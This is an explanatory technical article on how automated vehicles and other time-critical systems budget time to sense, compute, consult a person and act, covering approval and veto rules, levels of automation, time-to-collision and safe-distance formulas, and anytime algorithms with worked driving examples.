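# Time-critical decisions by automated systems: how long to think, how long to wait for a person, and when to act

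## What has to happen in a few seconds

An automated system is time-critical when a late action is as useless as a wrong one. A car with automatic emergency braking must brake while it still has room to stop, and a fighter aircraft with automatic ground-collision avoidance must pull up while it still has enough altitude. Trains, industrial robots and self-driving taxis work under the same constraint. Many of these machines also have a person on board or at a remote desk who may understand the situation better than the computer but needs time to respond.

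The designer therefore has to decide in advance how long the computer may go on analysing, whether it should consult the person, how long it should wait for a reply, and what it should do if none comes. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on sharing control between people and machines, traces one line of research on this problem to 1974, when a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois was trying to put artificial intelligence into the cockpit. The researchers kept running into cases where the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action.

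### From detection to effect

First, a radar, camera or other sensor detects something. The computer then has to work out what it is (a parked van, a plastic bag, a shadow) and predict where the object and the vehicle will be over the next few seconds. It compares its possible actions, which for a car are mostly braking and steering, and chooses one. It may then alert a person and wait. Finally, it sends a command to the brakes or control surfaces, and the vehicle begins to respond.

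Every step adds latency, the delay that a machine or communication link puts between an input and its effect. The action itself also takes time. A car at 50 km/h needs about two seconds of hard braking to stop on a dry road, however fast its computer is. Designers therefore work backwards from the collision to find the last safe moment, the latest time at which starting the fallback still avoids it. The fallback is the action the machine takes when no usable answer has come in time. Sensing, computing, asking a person and waiting for a reply all have to fit in before the last safe moment.

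Some of these steps can overlap. A computer can keep refining its estimate of the obstacle's position while it waits for a person. The person's own steps overlap less, because nobody can start thinking about an alert before noticing it.

Systems now in service automate some of the steps and leave others to people. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, detects another aircraft, predicts a collision, selects a manoeuvre and gives the crew an instruction such as "climb". In the version Inagaki describes, the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves and should begin it within 5 seconds. People can respond promptly and still carry out the action incorrectly. When a Boeing 757 approached high ground near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the crew reacted at once to the ground-proximity warning but did not retract the speed brakes, wing panels they had extended earlier to descend.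 Inagaki judges that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to think of a reason to want full thrust and speed brakes together.

It is sometimes better to delay a warning. Inagaki notes that if an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reached the speed at which the crew committed to flying. The sensors have already detected the fire by then, but the designers judged that sounding the bell sooner would do more harm than good.

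### Why a fast answer can be wrong

A controller that repeats its cycle every 50 milliseconds, which is ordinary for a vehicle, completes sixty cycles in three seconds. A car at 50 km/h moves about 70 cm during each one. People need from one second to several to give a useful answer, and in two seconds the same car travels 28 m. Pilots are trained and already watching the runway when an engine fails during take-off. According to Inagaki, they have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abandon the take-off and pull back the throttles.

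Still, the computer can misread the scene sixty times in a row. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, work this out for a car whose computer performs two checks, either of which may go wrong. One check classifies the traffic as unsafe or safe. The other establishes whether the driver is already braking. If the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe and the driver as inactive, it steps in. Write U for traffic that really is unsafe and NA for a driver who really is taking no action, and put quotation marks around the computer's classification of each. If the two checks fail independently, automatic braking prevents the accident with probability

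P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA).

For a system that only sounds a warning, the product has a third factor, the probability that the driver heeds the warning and reacts. If the three factors were, for illustration, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, braking, which depends only on the first two, would prevent 94% of the accidents, and warning would prevent 66%.

False alarms weaken this case for letting the machine act. The computer will sometimes classify safe traffic as unsafe, and the probability of that error is the same whether the system brakes or only beeps. A false warning annoys the driver and reduces trust in the system, but false braking can cause a rear-end collision. Engineers call an automatic action in a situation that was not dangerous a nuisance intervention.

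These formulas don't include processor speed. Extra processing cycles help only if they bring in new information, and sixty radar readings of the same metal plate in the road may all contain the same error. As a simple remedy, Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the computer collect more data and judge as late as possible. This has almost no downside for automatic braking, but a later warning, though better founded, leaves the driver less time to react.

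Inagaki's chapter gives an everyday example of a machine that is fast but wrong. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front. If another car cuts into the gap and the sensor misses it, the system keeps regulating the distance to the wrong car, cycle after cycle, which is reasonable given its sensor data. The driver, who reasonably assumes that the system has detected the new car, doesn't brake.

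A list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951 credited machines with quick response and reliable computation, and people with judgement, improvisation and inductive reasoning. Parts of it are out of date, such as the claim that people are better at storing information long-term, and critics whom Inagaki cites also found it too general. Newer evidence supports the point about improvisation. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. The study's sample includes only successes, so it cannot show how often pilots improvise and make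 things worse. Improvising also tends to take longer than three seconds.

### Approval rules and veto rules

A machine that consults a person cannot wait forever, so it needs a time-out, when it stops waiting and follows a preset rule. Under an approval rule, it acts only if a person says yes before the time-out. Under a veto rule, it acts at the time-out unless a person says no first.

Approval and veto rules produce the same results if the person always answers in time. If the person doesn't answer, a machine under an approval rule does not take the action it proposed, even in a real emergency, while a machine under a veto rule goes ahead and intervenes unnecessarily when the alarm is false. The choice between them depends on estimates of how often the person will fail to answer, how often the computer will be wrong, and which mistake does more harm.

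Engineers usually place the two rules on a ten-level scale of automation from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The table below paraphrases the simplified wording that Sheridan published in 1992. The last column is added here.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
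|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Offers a shortlist | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
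| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program so determines | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | The action has already happened |

Level 5 is the approval rule and level 6 the veto rule. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by the US National Research Council, describes the levels as qualitative and relative, so the numbers are labels rather than measurements. The step from 5 to 6 still matters more than most of the others, and Inagaki marks it as the point where the human stops being the final authority.

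His example of level 6 is the fighter's ground-collision system. The computer gives a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, it does nothing more, and if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre. This is a slightly odd veto, since the pilot stops the computer from taking over by doing what it was about to do. A designer has to give pilots another way to refuse when they think the warning is false.

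A machine can switch between levels of automation. Aegis, a combat system on warships, has a mode in which everything up to firing is automatic but an operator must press the button. It also has a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave the operator too little time to complete the required actions. A higher level is not always faster. Inagaki and two co-workers simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant at levels 5, 6 and 7, varying how reliable the operators and the automation were. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, even though level 7 involves no waiting, while level 7 was best for the operators' mental workload. A plausible explanation for the faster time at level 6 is that a person who can stop a faulty action early saves the time of undoing it, but this is a guess.

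Asking a person can also take several steps. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, criticise designs that hand a decision over once and then wait, because the delay causes problems for everyone who depends on the outcome. Their software plans a sequence of moves in advance, which can include passing the decision to a person, taking it back, and rearranging what the others are doing to gain time. They tested it on a system that assisted a research group with its daily business, where a late answer was presumably inconvenient but not dangerous. The planning problem is similar in a car, but far fewer moves are available.

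### In the loop and on the loop

A second set of terms describes the same choice by the person's role. A human in the loop must approve before the machine acts. A human on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself and "intervenes only on exception", in the words of *Human In The Loop*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Armed forces use the same terms. The US Department of Defense sorts weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Operators on the loop can monitor an engagement and halt it. A weapon with the human out of the loop needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

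The term "in the loop" fits the two rules closely. "On the loop" fits them more loosely because it covers both a veto rule and a machine that starts acting immediately but has a stop button.

Both vocabularies have critics. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. It proposes two separate axes, so that a design can aim high on both. One example would be emergency braking that the driver can override by pressing the accelerator firmly. In *The End of the Loop*, which is about military AI, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the loop was a helpful idea for simpler, linear systems but no longer suits complex ones. On this account, the idea appeals to us partly because placing a person in or on the loop makes us feel assured that humans are accountable.

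That worry is greater when time is short. A person who gets two seconds to veto something that takes four seconds to understand is on the loop in name only. People are also generally weak at monitoring. The National Research Council lists detecting unexpected, infrequent events among the vulnerabilities of air traffic controllers, and a person on the loop has to do roughly the same thing. Neogi and colleagues point out, however, that the Fitts report found people to be poor *passive* monitors, so they may monitor better if the task is better designed.

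The National Research Council recommends lower levels of automation for decisions with more uncertainty and risk, which favors requiring a person's approval. But short deadlines favor giving a person only a veto, or not consulting anyone. These considerations conflict in road emergencies, which tend to be uncertain and leave little time to act.

### Two scenes

Two invented scenes with fixed numbers show the tension in ordinary driving.

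In the town scene, a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when its sensors detect an obstacle 41.7 m ahead. At constant speed, the car would reach it in 3.0 s. The time budget runs from detection to the last safe moment, minus sensing and actuation delays. It is shorter than 3.0 s because the car needs part of the distance to brake. How long can the computer spend identifying the obstacle before it has to brake, and is there time to ask a person?

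In the motorway scene, a car is driving itself at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) when it detects that its lane is closed 250 m ahead, 9.0 s away at constant speed. The driver may not be paying attention. The car can issue a take-over request, called a transition demand in UN rules, which asks the driver to resume control. If the driver doesn't take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to the safest stop it can reach. The driver might well handle the closure better than the car would, by finding a gap in the next lane, but every second of waiting uses up 28 m of the road available for stopping. Should the car ask the driver to take over, and if so, when should it stop waiting and brake?

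## Finding the last safe moment to act

To find the last safe moment in either scene, engineers need to know how soon the collision would happen and how long the car needs to avoid it.

### Time to collision and time to brake

The usual starting point is the time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept moving as predicted. Hayward introduced it in 1972, and it is still the most widely used measure of its kind, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Collision avoidance in aircraft relies on a similar warning time. The simplest prediction assumes constant speed, so a car moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d has a time to collision of d/v. This is 3.0 s in the town scene and 9.0 s in the motorway scene.

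A car that brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The time to brake is how long the car can drive on before it must start braking:

time to brake = (d − v²/2a) / v = d/v − v/2a

On a dry road, the town car can brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 12.1 m. It can therefore drive on for 29.6 m, or 2.1 s, before braking. Allowing 0.5 s for sensing and actuation leaves a time budget of 1.6 s. On a wet road that permits only 4 m/s², the budget halves to 0.8 s.

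| | Town, dry | Town, wet | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Distance to the obstacle | 41.7 m | 41.7 m | 250 m |
| Time to collision | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Braking rate | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Braking distance | 12.1 m | 24.1 m | 96.5 m |
| Time to brake | 2.1 s | 1.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Time budget, after the 0.5 s allowance | 1.6 s | 0.8 s | 5.0 s |

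The motorway car brakes at 4 m/s² because a gentler stop gives the traffic behind it more time to react. Braking at 8 m/s² would extend its time budget to 6.8 s but leave no margin if the road turned out to be slippery.

The 0.5 s allowance has to cover the brakes as well as the sensors, because brakes take time to reach full force. Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, model braking as a force that grows at a constant rate until it hits a ceiling. In this model, a 0.3 s build-up makes the last safe moment earlier by about half that time, 0.15 s.

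Time to collision alone isn't enough to determine when to act, because the last safe moment also depends on speed. With 3.0 s to collision, a car at 100 km/h has to brake hard within 1.3 s, while the town car has 2.1 s. One alternative is to calculate the deceleration needed to avoid the collision, which is v²/2d for a stationary obstacle. For the town car, this is 2.3 m/s² when it detects the obstacle and rises to 8 m/s² at the last safe moment. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. *Acceleration Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment* reports that, on recorded real driving, an acceleration-based measure found a larger share of the critical situations than time to collision did, and that a larger share of the situations it flagged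 were critical.

### Steering and other escapes

A car that can no longer stop may still have time to steer round the obstacle. Moving sideways by a distance w at a lateral acceleration s takes √(2w/s), whatever the car's forward speed. A 2 m shift at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 s, so in the town scene the time to steer is 2.1 s, almost the same as the time to brake.

At higher speeds, a car can still steer around an obstacle after it is too late to stop. To stop at 8 m/s², it must start braking when the time to collision is at least 0.9 s at 50 km/h and 1.7 s at 100 km/h, while the 2 m swerve needs 0.9 s at either speed. The motorway car has to move a whole lane, say 3.5 m, which takes 1.2 s. In principle it could wait for 7.8 s and then swerve, but it would enter the next lane moving sideways at about 6 m/s, and that lane would have to be empty.

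Sometimes the best escape is to accelerate, for example to clear a junction before a crossing car arrives. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) defines the time left to start each manoeuvre, including a "time to kickdown" for flooring the accelerator. The time to react is the longest of these, since the situation is recoverable as long as one escape still works.

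A machine can use that longest time only if it is able and permitted to perform the manoeuvre. If its fallback is to brake in its lane, the last safe moment is the last moment to brake, even if a skilled driver could still swerve half a second later. Steering gives extra time only if the pavement or the next lane is free, which the computer may not have checked.

The formula for steering treats the car as a point that can accelerate sideways instantly, but a real car first has to turn its wheels and begin to rotate. Kovaceva and colleagues compared four models of a car, from a point mass to one that includes the sideways slip of the tyres and the car's rotation. The three simpler models misjudged the last moment to steer under some conditions. One of these was, to the researchers' knowledge, the most advanced model in commercial use for this calculation.

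A better model can still run quickly. In one example, a car travelling at 80 km/h with its wheels initially turned two degrees the wrong way needed about 2.14 seconds to steer clear. An ordinary PC calculated that time in 0.34 milliseconds. The calculation also includes a safety margin around the other vehicle, so that the corners of the two cars pass with room to spare.

### Simulating later and later starts

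Formulas work for a stationary obstacle on a straight road. For anything more complicated, a computer can simulate possible escapes. It lets a virtual car continue on its present course for a while, then makes it brake or steer as hard as possible and checks for a collision. It repeats this with later and later starts until every escape fails. The time until the last start that worked is the time left to react.

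Trying every start in steps of 0.1 s would take up to thirty rounds in the town scene, but the computer can skip most of them. If the car cannot escape by starting at 2.3 s, it cannot escape by starting at 2.6 s either, because driving on until 2.6 s was one of the options open to it at 2.3 s. The computer can therefore test the middle of the remaining range each time and discard half. Here is that search for braking on the dry road, where the car needs 12.1 m:

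| Start braking after | Road left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 20.9 m | Stops in time, try later |
| 2.3 s | 9.8 m | Too late, try earlier |
| 1.9 s | 15.3 m | Stops in time, try later |
| 2.1 s | 12.5 m | Stops in time, try later |
| 2.2 s | 11.1 m | Too late |

Five rounds give 2.1 s, which agrees with the formula. When several escapes are available, the computer checks them all in each round and counts the round as a success if any of them works.

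The calculated last safe moment depends on which escape maneuvers the computer considers. If it tries only full braking and one hard swerve, it may miss a combination of the two that would have worked later, and so underestimate the time left to react. That error makes it act early, which is safer than acting late but causes more unnecessary interventions.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set solves the problem of the incomplete list because it contains every combination of position and speed that a vehicle could have at a given moment without having hit anything on the way. Söntges, Koschi and Althoff compute this set in steps of 0.1 s in *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*. At each step they expand the set to every state the car could reach by accelerating, braking or steering, then remove the states where it would overlap with places other road users might be.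 If the set is empty after three seconds, the car has no guaranteed way to avoid a collision.

One method runs the halving search with reachable sets instead of a list of manoeuvres. Its virtual car is a circle that can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in any direction, which makes it more agile than most real cars. The set therefore contains everything a real car could do and some things it couldn't. If the set is empty, no escape exists, but a non-empty set doesn't guarantee an escape, so the method gives a latest possible value for the time to react.

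To see how close this limit comes to the truth, Söntges and colleagues also searched for actual escape paths with a trajectory planner.

| Scene | Latest escape the planner found | Time by which no escape is left |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the lane, rural road, 72 km/h | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Left turn at a junction, 25 km/h | 1.0 s | 1.1 s |
| T-junction with three other road users, 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |

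The true value lies between the two columns. At the T-junction, an escape beginning at 0.4 s would have needed an acceleration of 10.9 m/s², just above the limit. A robotaxi that has to avoid the collision by itself should use the earlier time, because the planner has found an escape that works from then. A driver-assistance system that only softens unavoidable crashes can leave the driver in control until the later time.

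Computing the set for one starting time took less than 100 milliseconds, plus about 30 milliseconds for each other road user to predict where they could be. The set shrinks as the options run out, which makes the calculation faster. When no escape was left, it took around a millisecond or less.

Other road users are harder to predict than the automated car itself. Another car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² could be 4 m ahead of its expected position after one second and 36 m ahead after three. If the computer has to avoid every place that others could reach, it soon has no safe path left. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) describes two common remedies, looking less far ahead and assuming that other road users obey traffic law. A planner that assumes others obey the law can guarantee only that its car will not be at fault in a collision, not that it will never collide.

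Althoff, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, sets the same goal for reachability analysis, noting that a car stuck in a traffic jam can't avoid being hit from behind. According to *Looking into the Future*, a magazine article in Faszination Forschung, Althoff's software looks three to six seconds ahead. Each time, it works out several possible manoeuvres, including an emergency one. That range covers the whole town scene, but the closed lane in the motorway scene is 9.0 s away, so the car would first have to plan for it and only later treat it as an emergency.

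*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* also argues that a car is needlessly cautious if it plans to avoid every place others could reach, because it will see more in a moment and can adjust. But if the car loses its sensors just after making a plan, it has to carry out that plan without new information, and only a path that avoids all those places is safe.

### Where time to collision misleads

Many of the problems with time to collision come from its assumptions about how others will move. Suppose one car follows another 20 m behind, both at 100 km/h. Neither is gaining on the other, so the time to collision is infinite. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear driver does nothing, they collide 2.2 s later. If the rear car is also accelerating at 3 m/s², they collide after 1.9 s.

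Westhofen and colleagues list measures that account for this. One computes the time to collision assuming the front car is braking steadily, which is quick to calculate but only makes sense when one car follows another. The worst-case time to collision is the time to the earliest collision that could result from any of the movements open to both road users. A measure this pessimistic catches every dangerous situation but also labels many harmless ones as dangerous.

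Time to collision can also fail when paths cross. Say the town car will reach a junction in 3.0 s, and a cyclist on the side road will reach the same spot in 3.2 s. If the computer treats both as moving points, they are never at the spot together, so the time to collision is again infinite. But the car is about 4.5 m long and takes 0.3 s to clear the spot, so the cyclist rides into its side. Modelling the vehicles' real shapes helps, but a small error in either speed can still turn a predicted collision into a predicted miss. Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on time to collision alone at urban junctions.

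At junctions, engineers often measure the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving the area where their paths cross and the other entering it. A gap of 0.2 s is a near miss, and a gap of 5 s is ordinary traffic. This time can only be measured afterwards, so a machine that has to act must predict it by comparing when each road user is expected to reach the crossing point.

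### A safe distance with the delay built in

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for judging when a self-driving car is too close to another and what it must then do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Where time to collision takes the front car's present speed for granted, their rule for following another car is to leave enough room in case it suddenly brakes hard. The minimum distance is

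d = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car can accelerate at up to A and will brake at b or harder, and the front car will brake no harder than B. The delay before the rear car starts to brake is ρ. The literature on these rules calls ρ the response time, but for an automated car it consists of latency.

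The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during the delay. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also needs room to stop. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the mathematics, explains that the rear car may do anything during the delay. The formula must therefore allow for the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates as hard as possible.

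For the stationary obstacle in the town scene, u is zero. With a 0.5 s delay and no acceleration, the minimum distance is 6.9 + 12.1 = 19.0 m. The car detects the obstacle at 41.7 m, so it has 22.7 m to spare, or 1.6 s of driving, which matches the time budget. If the car might be accelerating at 3 m/s² when the hazard appears, the minimum rises to 22.1 m and the budget falls to 1.4 s. If ρ also had to include a person's 2 s reaction time, the minimum would be at least 39.8 m, leaving less than 2 m to spare.

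Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that follows the rule never hits the car in front. The car starts at a safe distance. When the distance becomes unsafe, the car must brake at b or harder once the delay has passed, and it keeps braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that no collision happens in that interval. The next interval also starts from a safe distance, so the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a version of the proof in a theorem prover, software that checks every logical step, along with one for cars that approach each other head-on.

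The proof depends on its assumptions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can fail when the rear car has much better brakes than the front car, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose both travel at 25 m/s, the front car can brake at only 3 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second of accelerating at 3 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car closes in by almost 1.7 m before it slows to the front car's speed, so it needs at least that much room. The paper adds a second condition that covers such cases.

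The values of A, b, B and ρ are partly a social choice. If B is too low, a car with unusually good brakes can stop in less distance than the rules assume, and the guarantee fails. If B is infinite, the computer has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

### Choosing a safety margin

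A time budget of 1.6 s is only as good as the measurements behind it. The designer can find out how much each error would cost by changing one input at a time and recalculating the time to brake. For the town car on a dry road:

| What the computer got wrong | Time lost |
|---|---|
| The obstacle is a van reversing towards the car at 1 m/s | 0.26 s |
| The car is going 5% faster than measured | 0.19 s |
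| The brakes deliver 7 m/s² rather than 8 | 0.12 s |
| The obstacle is 1 m closer | 0.07 s |

If all four errors occur together, they use up 0.63 s. A designer who wants to cover that case sets aside that much as a safety margin, which leaves 1.0 s of the budget. If the errors are independent and rarely occur together, designers more often use the square root of the sum of their squares, which is only 0.35 s. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because heavy rain makes the road slippery and the sensors less accurate at the same time.

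Errors reduce the available time more on the motorway. The car loses 0.6 s if it is going 5% faster than assumed, 1.2 s if it brakes at 3 m/s² rather than 4, and 1.1 s if the queue ends 30 m before the closure. All three errors together cut the available time from 5.0 s to 2.2 s.

The friction error is a special case because it is so large. A wet road cuts 0.87 s from the town car's budget, more than the four smaller errors combined. On a wet road with an 8% downhill slope, gravity cancels about a fifth of the braking, which leaves a budget of roughly a third of a second. Worn tyres, hot brakes and water on the brake disc also shrink the budget, and the computer may not detect any of them.

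No single safety margin suits all braking and road conditions. Koopman and colleagues applied the safe-distance formula to two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s. The rear car needs about 40 m with normal braking on a good road, 727 m if it is on ice behind a car with excellent grip, and 1.4 m in the most favourable case.

Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as a flat dry road or a hill with ice, and calculate the worst case for each. The car switches between categories as conditions change, using evidence such as the temperature and the weather report. Approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather, it would move to a category that allows for ice before detecting any. The only remaining doubt is whether the car has picked the right category, and if it hasn't, the guarantee no longer holds. The car may also have to test its own brakes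 occasionally to learn what they can do.

A large margin would be simpler, but it would make the car brake for things that would never have been in its way. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 0.9 m in 0.63 s, about half the width of a car, so a car that brakes 0.63 s earlier will stop for some people who would have been clear of it. Early braking can be gentle, though. If the estimates were right, the town car that starts braking 0.63 s sooner needs only 4.6 m/s² to stop, a little over half of its maximum.

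Warnings have the same problem. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, found that earlier collision warnings are more likely to be unnecessary. Koopman and colleagues expect a self-driving car with very cautious settings to be safe but "quite annoying on the road".

Kovaceva and colleagues describe a compromise for cars with a driver, in which the system intervenes only when avoiding the crash would take an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The car acts somewhat before the last safe moment, at a point set by how hard people normally brake and steer. A robotaxi has no driver, so a needless stop mostly affects the passengers and the traffic behind.

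## Deciding how long the machine should think

In the town scene, the computer has 1.6 s before the car must brake. It could use that time to find out whether the obstacle is a parked van or an empty box, or whether there is room to pass it. Because the computer may run out of time before it finishes, the designer needs methods that can stop early and a rule for when to stop them.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

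Many programs produce no result until they finish. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, described what they called anytime algorithms, which give a result whenever they are interrupted. How useful the result is depends on how long the algorithm has run. Eric Horvitz had proposed the name "flexible computation" for the same idea in 1987, according to *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013).

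*You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) applies the idea to a neural network that finds objects in images. The network has early exits, which are points partway through its layers where it can output a prediction. It must have a valid prediction available at every moment, and its predictions must improve with time.

Planning a path is harder to interrupt. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) explains that planners of this kind first find some path to the goal and then shorten it. A planner interrupted in the first phase has produced no path. A car therefore needs a usable fallback before the planner starts, and the natural choice is braking in its lane, which takes almost no computation.

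The simplest way to stop the answers from getting worse is to keep the best plan so far and replace it only when a new one scores higher. In traffic, though, a stored plan can stop working while the computer looks for a better one. For example, a path that passes behind a pedestrian may be blocked if the pedestrian stops. So the computer has to check the stored plan against every new measurement while it searches.

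Some planners must be given their running time in advance. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) calls these contract algorithms. One with a contract for 0.8 s may have no answer after 0.7 s, but a designer can still use it by running it repeatedly with longer contracts. Runs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 s take 1.5 s in total, so they just fit the town car's budget, and the car can use the result of the 0.8 s run. If the deadline comes earlier, at 1.4 s, the car has to use the result of the 0.4 s run. In the worst case, doubling the contracts gives an answer from a run about a quarter as long as the time available.

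### The value of one more step

To decide when to stop, the designer needs to know how fast the answers improve. A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's output as a function of computing time. It usually rises steeply and then flattens out.

Let Q(t) be the expected value of acting on the answer available at time t, and C(t) the cost of having waited that long. The computer should run for another step of length h as long as

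Q(t + h) − Q(t) > C(t + h) − C(t).

Researchers call the left side minus the right side the value of computation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed principles for this kind of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, around 1990.

Suppose the town car's computer starts with a 20% chance of having misjudged the obstacle, and every 0.4 s of analysis halves that chance. A wrong decision loses 20 points. Waiting also loses points, one for every extra 1 m/s² of braking, because a car that brakes later has to brake harder and is more likely to be hit from behind. The points and error rates are invented, but the braking rates come from the town scene, which allows 0.5 s for sensing and actuation.

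| Further analysis | Gain from fewer errors | Braking needed | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 s | 2.0 | Rises from 2.8 to 3.3 m/s² | 0.5 | Continue |
| 0.4 to 0.8 s | 1.0 | Rises from 3.3 to 4.1 m/s² | 0.8 | Continue |
| 0.8 to 1.2 s | 0.5 | Rises from 4.1 to 5.3 m/s² | 1.3 | Stop and act |

The computer should act after 0.8 s, with half of its available time unused. If the penalty for a wrong decision were 60 points, it should keep thinking until 1.2 s. After 1.6 s the penalty for delay jumps, because the car can no longer stop in time. If the computer acts 0.1 s late, the car hits the obstacle at 14 km/h, and if it acts 0.2 s late, at 22 km/h.

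The rule depends on a good estimate of the next step's value. In *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, Horsch (2013) built such estimates from data on earlier runs and tested them on problems in which an agent navigates a maze. The estimates were somewhat too optimistic. In a car, that error would make the computer think for too long.

Path planners are especially hard to predict because they improve in jumps. The path may get slightly shorter for a while, then suddenly much shorter when the planner finds a way round the other side of an obstacle. *Learning When to Quit* deals with this by dividing time and path quality into a grid. For each cell, it computes whether stopping or continuing is better on average, taking later choices into account.

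A rule that looks only one step ahead can also stop too soon. One more noisy measurement may reveal little about which way an object is moving, but three more may make the direction clear. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* describes a method that looks further ahead and also accounts for the time spent checking progress.

*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of controlling several anytime algorithms at once. In a self-driving car, for example, giving the object detector an extra tenth of a second leaves the planner a tenth of a second less. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) adds that the usual value of computation treats each computation separately, but a robot with a deadline has to fit a series of them in before it.

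### Sixteen cycles in the town scene

If the computer repeats its analysis ten times a second, the town car's 1.6 s budget allows about sixteen cycles. In the first cycle, the computer stores a plan to brake at 8 m/s² when the budget runs out. This plan requires only the speed, the distance and an assumption about the road surface.

In each later cycle, the computer recalculates the last safe moment from the newest measurements and checks that the stored plan still works. It then uses the rest of the cycle to look for a better plan, such as an earlier, gentler stop or a path through a free lane. When the deadline arrives, a timer sends the stored plan to the brakes. The timer has to run separately from the planner, because a planner stuck in a long calculation cannot check the time.

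A designer who reserves the 0.63 s safety margin calculated earlier has only about ten cycles. On a wet road, the designer has eight cycles before subtracting any margin.

The car can also gain time by slowing down while the computer works. If the town car starts braking gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it detects the obstacle, it can wait 2.7 s instead of 1.6 s before ordering full braking, which gives the computer about eleven extra cycles. If the computer finds after 0.8 s that the obstacle is only a shadow, the car has lost about 6 km/h. The loss is small, although passengers will notice if it happens often.

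### The slow tail and the moving deadline

Average computing time is a poor guide to whether a plan will arrive in time. Suppose a planner usually takes 80 milliseconds but needs 400 once in a hundred cycles. Over sixteen cycles, the chance of at least one slow cycle is 15%. If a slow cycle begins just before the deadline, the new plan arrives about 0.3 s late. The designer can prevent this by using the timer and the stored plan, or by not starting a calculation that might run past the deadline.

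The deadline also depends on the scene. With the same obstacle 41.7 m ahead on a dry road, a car has a time budget of 4.0 s at 30 km/h, 1.6 s at 50 km/h and 0.4 s at 70 km/h. A computer that always planned for one second would leave 3.0 s unused when driving at 30 km/h and would hit the obstacle when driving at 70 km/h.

Different plans can also have different deadlines. If the motorway car's computer keeps working on a lane change after its 5.0 s budget for braking has run out, the car can no longer stop in time at the planned braking rate, and its safety depends increasingly on a gap in the next lane.

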